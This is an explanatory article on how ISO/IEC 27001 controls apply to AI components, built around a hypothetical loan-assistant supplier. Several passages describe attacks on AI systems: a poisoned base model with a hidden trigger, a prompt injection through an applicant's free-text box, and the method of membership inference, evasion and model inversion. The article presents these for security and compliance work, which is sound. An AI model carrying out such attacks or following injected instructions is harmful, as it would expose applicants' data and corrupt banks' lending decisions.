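# Compliance of AI Components with International Information-Security Standards

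## Security standards, audits and the parts of an AI system

An information-security standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations for protecting information and the systems that hold it. Organisations use such standards to run their own security and to assess their suppliers. A bank buying software, for example, can ask the supplier for evidence that an outside auditor has checked its security, instead of sending its own people. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *ISO 27001*, a guide from the compliance vendor Bright Defense, the ISO survey for 2024 counted 96,709 valid certificates covering 179,877 sites. ISO had changed its counting method, so the figure does not reliably show growth.

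Companies now have to fit AI systems into existing security standards and audits. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information of every kind, but none of its controls mentions a model, a training dataset or a prompt. Auditors and their clients therefore have to work out which control applies to which part of an AI system and agree on what counts as proof. One proposed source of that proof is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what an AI system contains.

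A hypothetical software supplier sells banks an assistant that assesses loan applications. The assistant contains an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The supplier has fine-tuned this model, or trained it further, on past loan applications. A retrieval index, a searchable store of documents, lets the assistant look up a bank's lending policies. To draft explanations for applicants, the assistant sends text to a commercial model that another company runs on its own servers and sells through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. A tool connector fetches credit records from a credit bureau. Ordinary software libraries handle the assistant's remaining functions.

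### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages an area such as quality, energy use or security, rather than technical specifications for a product. ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides these standards into Type A, which contain requirements that an organisation can claim to meet, and Type B, which contain only recommendations. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, are both Type A. Because they share a common structure, a company can run one combined system for both.

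The current text is ISO/IEC 27001:2022, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022), to which ISO (2024) has added an amendment on climate action. The standard covers the information-security management system (ISMS), which is the set of policies, risk process, controls and reviews an organisation uses to manage information security. An ISMS is meant to preserve three properties of information: confidentiality (only authorised people can see it), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) and availability (people can get it when they need it). An organisation of any size or type can use the standard, but it cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which set out the management process.

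The process starts with scope. Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to define and document the boundaries of its ISMS. The loan-assistant supplier could include its whole business or only its customer-support platform, but a certificate for the support platform would give a bank no assurance about the team that trains the model. The same clause requires the organisation to consider its dependencies on work that others perform, so the supplier must consider the commercial model and the credit bureau, although it runs neither.

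The next step is risk assessment, in clause 6.1.2. The organisation sets its criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information within the scope, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are, compares the result with its criteria, and ranks the risks for treatment. For the supplier, one integrity risk is that somebody slips false records into the dataset of past applications before fine-tuning. One availability risk is an outage at the commercial model's provider, which would leave banks unable to send explanations.

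This design has two limits. Each organisation sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, so two suppliers can hold the same certificate while accepting quite different levels of risk. The three properties also do not cover everything that can go wrong with an AI system. If the assistant has learned from past lending decisions to reject creditworthy applicants, nobody has leaked, altered or lost any information, so a competent risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 could miss the problem entirely.

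Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, in which the organisation chooses how to deal with each risk and determines which controls that requires. A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a rule on who may log in or a backup routine. The organisation can design controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares its choices with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 reference controls, to check that it has overlooked nothing necessary, although people often treat the annex as a form to fill in from top to bottom. ISO/IEC state that the list is not exhaustive. Annex A does not mention poisoned training data, for example, but an AI supplier that finds this risk in its own assessment can add a control for it.

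The 93 controls fall into four groups:

| Group | Number of controls | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | Inventories, suppliers, incidents, legal duties |
| People | 8 | Screening, training, remote working |
| Physical | 14 | Entry to buildings, equipment, cabling |
| Technological | 34 | Access, logging, software changes, testing |

The organisation records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reason for including each one, whether each is in place, and the reason for leaving out any Annex A control. For example, a supplier that rents all its computing and has no premises might exclude A.7.12, on cabling security. The risk owners must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. The Statement of Applicability is often more informative to an outsider than the certificate, because it shows what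 the organisation decided to do.

The organisation then carries out the plan, controls the outside products and services relevant to its ISMS, and repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. Internal auditors check whether the system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether it works in practice. Top management reviews their findings along with other evidence, such as monitoring results and changes in customers' needs. When something fails to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it and consider whether the same fault could exist elsewhere. Outside auditors work largely from the records that most of these steps produce.

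### Guidance, certificates, assurance reports and laws

A supplier that advertises its loan assistant as "compliant" may be making any of four claims, which differ considerably in the evidence that supports them.

The weakest claim a supplier can make is that it follows guidance. ISO/IEC 27002, for instance, gives detailed advice on the controls that Annex A lists in a sentence or two each. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a standard that came out in October 2026, describes that standard's similar advice on attacks against AI systems, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process. For each threat, the standard offers about a page on consequences, detection and mitigation. A supplier would benefit from reading the standard but cannot be certified against it, because ISO allows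 certification only against a document that contains requirements. Buyers do get this wrong. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a fact sheet on a procurement standard that is also guidance, describes offers of certification against it as having "no value". An independent party may still examine how well an organisation follows that guidance and issue an opinion.

ISO/IEC 27000, the overview of the standards family, is also guidance. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27000:2026* explains that the new edition is no longer a terminology document, which is awkward because ISO/IEC 27001 still refers readers to ISO/IEC 27000 for definitions.

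A certificate is a stronger claim because someone other than the supplier makes it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for this field, reserves "certification" for statements by a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user in the thing it assesses. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* explains. Separate certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers' competence. A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the organisation stops meeting the requirements. The bank could also send its own auditors (a second-party audit), and the supplier can audit itself internally (a first-party audit), but only a third-party audit can lead to a certificate.

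An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the management system within its stated scope, so the supplier's certificate does not certify the loan assistant or the model inside it. The certificate also does not settle questions of liability, because under the 2020 vocabulary a statement of conformity is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

An assurance report contains an accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. Software suppliers most often show their customers a SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In the fuller version, Type 2, the accountant tests the controls over a period of months and reports the results, including failures. A bank can therefore see which control failed and how often, which a certificate would not show. Suppliers sometimes mistakenly call themselves "SOC 2 certified", but the report is an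 opinion with supporting evidence, and the reader has to judge whether the failures matter.

Laws apply to suppliers whether or not they have agreed to them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to list software components in their technical documentation, the file that a manufacturer or provider must keep by law to show that a product meets its requirements. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on AI inventories in May 2026, but its recommended elements are explicitly not mandatory. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts this voluntary guidance with parallel obligations under the EU AI Act, which bind companies once they take effect. The firm adds that following the guidance could help with at least some of those obligations.

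ISO notes that a law or a contract makes certification compulsory in some industries. Control A.5.31 of ISO/IEC 27001 also calls for organisations to identify and document the legal requirements relevant to their information security, and their approach to meeting them. An auditor can confirm that the supplier has such a list and keeps it up to date, but regulators and courts decide whether the loan assistant complies with each law on it.

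### What makes an AI component different

An AI component is any separately identifiable part of an AI system, such as a model, a dataset, a prompt template (fixed instructions that a developer wraps around each request), a retrieval index, a hosted model service, an agent tool or a software library. The loan assistant has most of these. They differ in where their behaviour comes from and who can alter it.

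| Part of the loan assistant | Type of component | Where its behaviour comes from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model | Weights, from the developer's training and the supplier's fine-tuning | The supplier |
| Past loan applications | Dataset | The records and the decisions attached to them | The supplier, and the banks that provide records |
| Store of lending policies | Retrieval index | The documents in it | Anyone with permission to add documents |
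| Commercial model | Hosted model service | Weights and settings that the provider keeps | The provider |
| Credit-bureau connector | Agent tool | Readable code, and the model output that triggers it | The supplier, and the bureau at its end |
| Ordinary libraries | Software library | Source code | The library's maintainers, once the supplier installs a new version |

Security teams know how to handle flaws in software libraries, even when the response goes badly. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library. The library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026). Finding every affected system was very difficult. But the library had a name and version numbers, the flaw had a public identifier, engineers could read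 the faulty code, and installing a corrected version removed the problem.

Very little of that applies to the supplier's fine-tuned model. The program that runs the model is ordinary code, but its lending recommendations depend on the weights, which come from training on data. An attacker who corrupts the training data can therefore change how the assistant treats applicants without changing any code. A reviewer who opens the weights file to look for the damage will find a huge quantity of numbers and no readable rule for refusing a loan. The supplier can confirm which file it is running by computing a hash, a short value that changes if the file changes, but this does not show what the model will do with an unusual application.

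With the commercial model, the supplier does not even have the file. The provider can replace the weights, adjust a filter or rewrite hidden instructions behind an unchanged API address, and the supplier will see no difference on its own machines. The nearest official discussion concerns hosted software in general. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and seventeen partner agencies observe that such software changes so often that a new component list for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer. Unannounced changes also weaken the ISO/IEC 27001 process, in which significant changes are supposed to trigger a new risk assessment. A supplier that never learns of a change will not know to begin one. It can rely on the assessments it makes at planned intervals, or negotiate a contractual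 right to be notified.

The connector to the credit bureau poses a milder version of the problem. Its code is as readable as any library's, so a conventional review can establish what it does when it runs. But a model's output determines when it runs and with what request, so to establish those the reviewer would have to examine the model's weights.

Component inventories began with conventional software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components of a piece of software and how they depend on one another. CISA and its partners allow the author of an SBOM to leave out files that contain no code, and these arguably include model weights and datasets.

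An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls an SBOM for AI, extends that list to models, datasets and other AI components. It supplements the ordinary SBOM, which the loan assistant still needs for its libraries.

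## How AI components fit the controls of ISO/IEC 27001

Annex A is worded broadly enough to cover a language model as well as a filing cabinet. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 follows the same numbering, so the advice on A.5.9 is in clause 5.9. An organisation may meet a control in another way, but the guidance is the fullest official account of each control's purpose and the records an organisation would normally have to show. The wording of the controls nearly always fits the loan assistant, but the usual records are a difficulty because most of them describe code, servers and contracts.

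### Asset inventory and classification

A.5.9 requires the organisation to keep an inventory of its information and associated assets, with an owner for each. The usual evidence is an asset register listing servers, laptops, applications and databases, plus records of periodic reviews. Under the guidance, the owner makes sure colleagues classify and protect the asset, reviews who has access to it, and arranges its secure deletion at the end of its life.

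Suppose a data scientist at the supplier downloads an open-weight model as an experiment. The results are good, so the team fine-tunes the model and an engineer builds it into the loan assistant. The register has correct entries for the loan assistant and the customer database but none for the model, so nobody reviews who can overwrite the weights or reads the licence. If researchers later report that attackers tampered with the model's download page, nobody at the supplier will realise that the warning concerns them. The omission also weakens other controls, because ISO and IEC treat an accurate inventory as a prerequisite for managing vulnerabilities.

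It is not entirely clear whether the missing entry breaches A.5.9. SecAware's *What are "information assets"?* (2022) describes years of argument over the term within the standards committee, which eventually reached a fragile truce so that work could continue. IsecT's *Information asset checklist* (2022) adds that the guidance gives only a few examples. ISO/IEC define an asset as anything that has value to the organisation, which plainly covers a model on which the whole product depends. But they also let the organisation choose how detailed its inventory is and group assets that together provide a service, so the supplier could claim that its single entry for the loan assistant includes the model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the guidance that owners are responsible for listing and linking the components that support a technology asset, down to software sub-components.

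*ISO 27001 Annex A 5.9 Inventory of information and other associated assets*, by the consultancy High Table, advises AI companies to list the configuration of a training cluster in their asset inventory rather than every processor in it, but to track each dataset from creation to deletion. It also recommends listing embeddings, the numerical representations of text that a retrieval index searches, because a thief could reconstruct much of the original text from them. *General controls*, by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, lists more assets, including validation and test data, training settings, experiment records, system prompts and the model's intended behaviour, which a tester needs in writing to decide whether the model has failed.

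A.5.12 requires the organisation to classify information according to its needs for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the requirements of interested parties. Organisations usually show a written scheme and labelled documents as evidence of compliance. The sample scheme in ISO/IEC 27002 has four levels based only on confidentiality, from disclosure that causes no harm to disclosure that threatens the organisation's survival. Under such a scheme, the open-weight base model would be in the lowest level and receive the weakest protection, because anyone can download it. Yet an attacker who altered the supplier's copy could change lending recommendations at every bank that uses the assistant. Under the ISO/IEC 27002 guidance, public information can still need protection for its integrity and availability.

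The fine-tuned model needs a different classification from its base model. ISO/IEC guidance allows an organisation to classify an asset by the information it stores or processes, so the supplier can give the model the same classification as the loan applications used to fine-tune it. A supplier that lists the model as software is likely to miss the need for a different classification.

### Suppliers and cloud services

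A.5.19 requires a process for managing supplier risks, and A.5.20 requires the organisation to agree security requirements with each supplier. A.5.21 extends this to the information and communication technology (ICT) supply chain, including suppliers' own suppliers. A.5.22 covers monitoring and changes in service, while A.5.23 covers how an organisation acquires, uses and leaves cloud services. Companies usually provide as evidence a list of suppliers ranked by risk, signed contracts, certificates or SOC 2 reports from important suppliers, and notes from an annual review.

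A valid certificate can give false assurance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the software company SolarWinds held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations throughout the period in which attackers had compromised its build pipeline, the system that turns source code into finished software. A certificate from the provider of the commercial model can likewise miss a conventional security failure of this kind, and it does not cover the model's behaviour at all.

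The open-weight model poses a more basic problem for A.5.20, because there is nobody to agree security requirements with. Its developer has published a file under a licence and may never learn that the supplier exists. ISO/IEC recognise that an organisation cannot always impose requirements on a supplier. When it cannot, it should use the guidance when choosing the product and add its own compensating controls.

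Under the guidance on A.5.21, the supplier can compare the file's hash with the one the developer published, which takes seconds and shows that nobody altered the file on the way. The supplier should also obtain assurance that it can trace critical components to their origin and that the product works without "unexpected or unwanted features". Both are much harder for a model. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, in an article for the industry group SAFECode, notes that AI components are difficult to trace to their origin, and that model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, follow no standard format and leave out software package details. The guidance also recommends requesting a component list, but an ordinary SBOM may leave out weights and datasets, so the supplier could learn nothing about the model even from a complete and accurate list.

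Nobody can find unwanted features in a model by reading its weights. ISO/IEC observe that buyers generally cannot inspect a vendor's quality control and can instead rely on its reputation. This is sensible advice for choosing between developers, but a developer's reputation provides no evidence about a particular file.

The provider of the commercial model can change it without notice. For example, it could replace the weights behind the API, and the assistant's letters to rejected applicants could begin to leave out the main reason for refusal. The supplier's change log would be empty because the supplier had changed nothing. Its configuration record would show the same model name, and its next supplier review could be seven months away.

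The guidance in clause 5.20 suggests a contract term that gives the customer advance notice of changes and the option to refuse them. Clause 5.22 recommends monitoring changes in the service, including new versions. Clause 5.23 advises cloud customers to consider requiring notice before any substantive change that affects them, such as a change of software. But the provider may not regard new weights as a substantive change, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that cloud agreements are often not open to negotiation. A small supplier will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

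If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the supplier can request one instead of the current version. It can also send the same few hundred test applications to the model every night and compare the resulting letters with approved ones. ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to review the consequences of unintended changes and act on any harm. Not knowing about a change would therefore be a poor defence, particularly if the supplier had no way to detect one.

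### Intellectual property

A.5.32 requires procedures to protect the intellectual property rights of the organisation and of others. The usual evidence is a register of software licences with proof of purchase, sometimes backed by a tool that reads the licence of each installed library.

Such a register covers only part of what the supplier needs to know. The base model has its own licence, which may restrict certain uses. The past loan applications came from banks, and a contract that lets the supplier process applications on a bank's behalf does not necessarily let it train a model on them. ISO/IEC say that agreements for outside data should make clear what processing they permit, and advise stating where the data came from. The supplier can do this for the banks' records but not for the base model, because a licence to use the weights does not prove that the developer had the right to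 use the training data. Ngo adds that developers of closed models may treat information about their training data as proprietary, so an inventory entry for such a model may contain little beyond the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash.

### Technical vulnerabilities

A.8.8 requires an organisation to obtain information about technical vulnerabilities in the systems it uses, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. With ordinary libraries, much of this is automatic. A newly disclosed flaw receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A scanner compares the catalogue with the names and versions of the installed libraries, and an engineer installs the fix for any match. Scan reports and patch records are the usual evidence.

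An attacker could poison the base model before the supplier downloads it, so that any application naming a certain fictitious employer receives a favourable recommendation. The scanner would find nothing, because no line of code is faulty and no CVE number exists. Its report would still be correct about the libraries.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) argues that the CVE catalogue, its companion list of weakness types (CWE) and the US National Vulnerability Database suit static flaws in code but do not account for vulnerabilities that arise from a model's behaviour or training data. The standard severity score, CVSS, measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it is poorly suited to attacks whose effect is worse decisions. The paper proposes a separate database of AI vulnerabilities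 with fifteen fields per record, including the affected model, the type of weakness, its root cause, how an attacker could exploit it and how to mitigate it.

Their worked example is membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitations of the target model on similar data and compares their answers on records they were trained on with their answers on other records. Another model, trained on those differences, then uses the target's answers to judge whether a record was in its training data. Fazelnia and colleagues give this attack a severity of 9.0 out of 10, although they acknowledge that reliable scoring for AI vulnerabilities needs more research. The example supports their caution, because its target was trained on images of handwritten digits, where membership reveals almost nothing. The same attack on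 the loan assistant could reveal that a named person had applied for credit. A bank would need to know what data the model was trained on before it could use the score.

A.8.8 covers a poisoned model even if it has no CVE number, because ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or control that a threat can exploit. The guidance recommends planned penetration tests and a public contact point for people who find flaws. Where no fix exists, it suggests workarounds, switching off the affected capability, filtering traffic or closer monitoring. The supplier could test the model with suspicious phrases, send affected applications to a human, and go back to an earlier model. Testing is the weakest of these measures because the tester has to guess the trigger, and a clean result shows only that the phrases tried had no effect.

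For the commercial model, ISO/IEC make the provider responsible for vulnerabilities in the service and say that the agreement should include a process for reporting what the provider does about them. The supplier remains responsible for its own components, such as the connector and the prompt templates.

### Configuration, logging and monitoring

A.8.9 requires an organisation to establish, document, implement, monitor and review the configurations of its hardware, software, services and networks, partly to prevent unauthorised or incorrect changes. As evidence, security teams usually present standard settings for each type of server, a log of changes and reports from a tool that checks for deviations.

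Some of the loan assistant's most important settings are written as sentences in its prompt template. For example, the template may contain an instruction that the commercial model must never mention another applicant's details. If an engineer deletes that instruction while tidying the text, checking the servers against their standard settings will not reveal the change. The same problem applies to the model name in each API request, the number of documents the index retrieves and the connector's permissions. The supplier can close this gap fairly easily by keeping templates and settings under version control and recording the owner, the date of the last change and the related assets, as ISO/IEC suggest for configuration records. However, the supplier cannot record settings that the commercial provider does not disclose.

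Control A.8.15 requires an organisation to produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, faults and other relevant events. ISO/IEC suggests logging events such as log-ons, file access, changes to settings, use of special privileges and transactions. Such a log might show that a bank employee requested a recommendation at 10:14 and that the assistant returned one without error. This is enough for an access record, but an investigator who wants to know why the assistant recommended rejecting the applicant also needs the model version, the full prompt, the documents retrieved, the connector's requests and the output.

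Keeping these records creates a new store of applicants' financial details. ISO/IEC warn that logs can contain personal information and need suitable protection, so the supplier has to weigh how much detail to keep, and for how long, against the risk of exposure. They also say that users, even those with special privileges, should not be able to delete logs of their own activities. It would be prudent to apply that rule to the account the assistant runs under.

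Under A.8.16, an organisation must monitor networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour. It typically measures normal activity first and sets alerts for departures from it. The guidance lists traffic from known malicious addresses, overloads and unauthorised scanning among its examples. Alerts for these events would not detect the assistant starting to reject creditworthy applicants from one region. But the examples also include system behaviour that is unusual compared with expected behaviour, which gives the supplier good grounds for tracking approval rates and connector requests under this control.

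Two problems remain even then. If the model was poisoned before the supplier measured normal activity, the baseline includes the poisoned behaviour. The other problem is model drift, in which applicants' circumstances change slowly while the model stays the same, so its recommendations can get worse without any single day looking unusual.

### Secure development and testing

Seven controls cover software development. They require rules for secure development (A.8.25), security requirements for applications (A.8.26), principles for secure engineering (A.8.27) and secure coding (A.8.28). They also cover security testing (A.8.29), outsourced development (A.8.30) and the separation of development, test and production environments (A.8.31). As evidence, an organisation would usually show its development policy, records of code reviews, a threat model, test reports and a diagram of the separate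 environments.

Some of this guidance suits AI components well. An applicant might type into a free-text box an instruction to fetch a neighbour's credit record, and the model might follow it. Clause 8.27 recommends giving each part of a system only the access it needs and distrusting input from external applications. If the supplier follows that advice, the connector will accept requests only for the applicant whose file is open, whatever the model outputs. Clause 8.28 suggests that, in critical applications, simple code should check that a complex algorithm's output falls within safe bounds before the application uses it. The checking code is much easier to verify than the algorithm, and the check is a good way to limit the damage from a model whose internal workings nobody can review.

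Customary threat modelling is less dependable for AI components. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is a case study of a security-monitoring product whose AI component can act by itself. The team applied STRIDE (a scheme of threat categories), OWASP's list of common web application risks and MITRE ATT&CK (a catalogue of attackers' techniques) to the product's conventional parts. In the team's judgement, none of these established methods covered unsafe autonomous actions, model drift, misuse of the component's privileges or prompt manipulation, so it took those threats from the AI section of another control catalogue. The study covered only one product and did not test whether an experienced analyst could have adapted the older methods. Still, a supplier could apply all three properly and produce a threat model that omits the part of the product that acts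 by itself.

Clause 8.29 recommends a test plan with inputs, expected outputs and criteria for judging the results, to check that the system works as expected "and only as expected". A function that calculates monthly repayments has one right answer for each input, but a letter explaining a refusal can be acceptable or unacceptable in many ways, and no test set covers every application that a bank might submit. OWASP recommends adding tests for prompt injection and data poisoning, followed by continual checks for discrimination and outdated models. Citing a 2023 industry benchmark, it adds that AI teams often neglect automated testing of their code because they mistake a well-performing model for proof that the code is correct.

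Control A.8.30 applies when the supplier hires another firm to fine-tune the model. ISO/IEC recommend obtaining evidence that the firm did enough testing to guard against malicious content and known vulnerabilities. The control does not readily fit the base model, because the supplier did not commission it.

A.8.31 conflicts with normal practice in AI. ISO/IEC advise against copying sensitive information into development and test environments unless those environments have equivalent controls. Many software companies comply by keeping customer data out of development. The supplier cannot do this because it fine-tunes its model on real loan applications. OWASP notes the same contrast between AI and conventional engineering. The supplier must therefore show that its training environment has equivalent controls, including restricted access and logging. It can also mask names and account numbers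 before training, although ISO/IEC caution that the remaining details may still identify a person indirectly.

### Retraining and other changes

A.8.32 requires an organisation to follow change management procedures when it changes its information systems. ISO/IEC recommend assessing the impact of a change, authorising it, testing it, planning its release, preparing to reverse it if necessary, and recording these steps. The usual evidence is a set of tickets, each with an approval, a test result and a link to the changed lines of code.

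Retraining can bypass that process. Every quarter, a scheduled job fine-tunes the supplier's model on the latest applications and deploys the new weights. The code that does this has not changed since an engineer approved it two years ago. The software change records are therefore complete, but the assistant's recommendations have changed without a decision by any named person.

Replacing a model's weights should count as a change to the information system. 27kay's *ISO 27001 and AI*, a consultancy blog post, states that change management should cover model updates, and Ngo treats retraining as a reason to create a new inventory record. Deciding what the change ticket should contain is harder. A reviewer can read altered code but would learn little from a very long list of differences between old and new weights. The supplier can instead run both models on a fixed set of past applications,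 report how many recommendations changed and for whom, and set limits beyond which a person must approve the release. OWASP recommends keeping versions of the code, settings, training data and model together. Without the matching set, the supplier may be unable to restore the previous state or explain how the new one arose.

The retrieval index is even harder to fit into change management. When a bank employee uploads a revised lending policy, the assistant's behavior changes that afternoon, but most people would call this adding a document rather than changing a system. Sending every upload through full change management would make the index nearly useless. A lighter process would probably be enough, in which named people can upload documents, a second person approves those that affect decisions, and the bank records what the index contained on each date.

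### Personal data in weights

A.5.34 requires the organisation to meet applicable privacy requirements, and A.8.10 requires it to delete information stored in its systems when that information is no longer needed. The usual evidence is a retention schedule and a log of completed deletions. ISO/IEC also recommend deleting old versions, copies and temporary files wherever they are.

Suppose a former applicant asks for their record to be deleted and is legally entitled to this. The supplier removes the record from its database and the training dataset, and logs both deletions. However, the fine-tuned model has already learned from the record, and membership inference can use a model's answers to reveal which records it was trained on. It would be risky for the supplier to argue that the weights do not "store" information in the sense of A.8.10 because no one can open the file and find the applicant's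 name. The control is meant to prevent unnecessary exposure of sensitive information, and an attack may be able to extract some of it from the model.

Secure deletion software cannot remove a record from a trained model, because no separate piece of the file holds it. The surest remedy is to retrain from the base model without the record and delete the old weights, but doing this for every request is expensive. The supplier could collect requests and carry them out at the next scheduled retraining, if the law allows that delay. To reduce the problem beforehand, Fazelnia and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled noise during training so that the model's outputs stay nearly the same with or without any one person's record. They also suggest giving users less precise output. For any of this to work, the supplier must know which version of the dataset produced each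 model. It must also know which document each embedding came from, because embeddings can remain after somebody deletes the document.

### Do the existing controls suffice?

Security practitioners disagree about whether Annex A is enough for AI. 27kay argues that organisations need no separate framework for AI security risks because the 2022 controls already cover them. The text of the standard lends this some support, since ISO/IEC describe its requirements as generic and organisations can add controls to those in Annex A. OWASP largely agrees. It considers ISO/IEC 27000 to 27005 applicable to AI because AI systems are IT systems, and it sees no need for an isolated framework for secure AI development.

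However, OWASP says that security teams must also consider attacks during development and attacks through a model's input. ISO/IEC 27005, the guidance on risk management, does not mention threats specific to AI. OWASP finds that A.8.25 covers secure development in principle but devotes only a page to a very large subject. A.5.37, on documented operating procedures, covers only a very small part of what an AI development programme needs.

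The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has written a separate catalogue of AI controls. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including a model-security domain with 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of weights. The size of the catalogue is weak evidence that Annex A is inadequate, because the matrix extends the Alliance's existing cloud catalogue and much of it covers conventional subjects such as data centres and encryption. Bregkou compares the matrix with five other frameworks, but not with ISO/IEC 27001. The Alliance also runs an assurance programme based on the matrix, which gives it an interest in finding that a separate catalogue is needed.

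One of those comparisons supports the older controls. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no equivalent for 104 of the 247 objectives. According to Bregkou, 97 of these are conventional matters that AIUC-1 leaves by design to companion frameworks such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. The Cloud Security Alliance also points to ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 controls that may close partial gaps between its matrix and ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The abstract of *ISO/IEC 27090*, the new guidance on attacks against AI, describes established security practices as still essential.

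The wording of Annex A already covers an unregistered model, a silent update by a provider, a backdoor in weights and a scheduled retraining, and arguably personal data in weights, so the claim that AI needs a wholly new set of security controls is weak. But in each case the supplier's usual evidence could be complete and honest without revealing the problem. The neutral wording also gives an auditor few specific requirements to enforce. If the supplier says that its register is detailed enough for its needs, the auditor has to argue from the purpose of A.5.9, because its text does not mention models.

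The controls are best read as sufficient for security only once an organisation has worked out and documented what each one means for models, data and prompts. A specialised catalogue helps with this, mainly by listing threats and tests that a team would otherwise overlook. Even then, the ISMS may not cover unfair lending decisions.

### Gaps in the usual evidence

| Control | Usual evidence | What it misses |
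|---|---|---|
| A.5.9 Inventory | Asset register with owners | Models, datasets, prompts and embeddings inside a listed application |
| A.5.12 Classification | Confidentiality levels and labels | Integrity of public weights; sensitivity of models trained on private data |
| A.5.19, A.5.20 Suppliers and agreements | Supplier list, contracts, certificates | Open-weight developers with no contract; behaviour of hosted models |
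| A.5.21 ICT supply chain | Software component lists, matching hashes | Origin of weights and training data; hidden behaviour in a genuine file |
| A.5.22, A.5.23 Supplier changes and cloud services | Annual reviews, service reports | Unannounced model changes between reviews |
| A.5.32 Intellectual property | Software licence register | Permission to train on data; the developer's rights in its training data |
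| A.5.34, A.8.10 Privacy and deletion | Retention schedule, deletion log | Personal data that remains in weights and embeddings |
| A.8.8 Vulnerabilities | Scan reports, patch records | Weaknesses in weights or training data that have no CVE number |
| A.8.9 Configuration | Standard server settings, change log | Prompt templates, retrieval settings and the provider's hidden settings |
| A.8.15 Logging | Access and transaction logs | Model version, prompt, retrieved documents and tool requests behind an output |
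| A.8.16 Monitoring | Alerts on traffic and system load | Slow drift; poisoned behaviour already present in the baseline |
| A.8.25 to A.8.28 Secure development | Policy, code reviews, threat model | Threats outside the standard methods; behaviour that comes from weights |
| A.8.29, A.8.30 Testing and outsourced development | Test reports with expected outputs | Untested inputs and unknown triggers; base models that nobody commissioned |
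| A.8.31 Separate environments | Environment diagram, ban on live data in development | Real personal data in the training environment |
| A.8.32 Change management | Approved tickets linked to code | Scheduled retraining, new documents in an index, changes by a model provider |

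## The AI standards that supplement ISO/IEC 27001

Five newer standards can help an organisation decide how Annex A applies to its models and data. ISO and IEC wrote four of them, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, wrote the fifth.

| Standard | Subject | First published | Kind of document | Leads to a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | October 2026 | Guidance | No |
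| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | December 2023 | Requirements, with guidance in an annex | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | 2023 | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | AI system impact assessment | May 2025 | Guidance | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI models and systems | April 2025, as a technical specification | Requirements and recommendations | Not for a management system, though an assessor can check an AI system against it |

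### ISO/IEC 27090 and attacks on AI systems

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, on 14 October 2026, after four years of work. According to its official scope, the standard covers threats specific to AI systems throughout their life cycle, the consequences of those threats, and ways to detect and mitigate them. It is meant for organisations that develop AI and for those that only use it, so both the supplier of the loan assistant and its client banks could work from it.

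IsecT's summary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, lists at least a dozen kinds of attack, including data poisoning, prompt injection and membership inference. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that the model will misjudge. For example, an applicant might describe an irregular income in a way that reliably raises their score. In model inversion, an attacker studies a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about its training data. Model stealing is the theft of the trained model or the data behind it. In output injection, an attacker uses the model's output to attack the program that reads it next.

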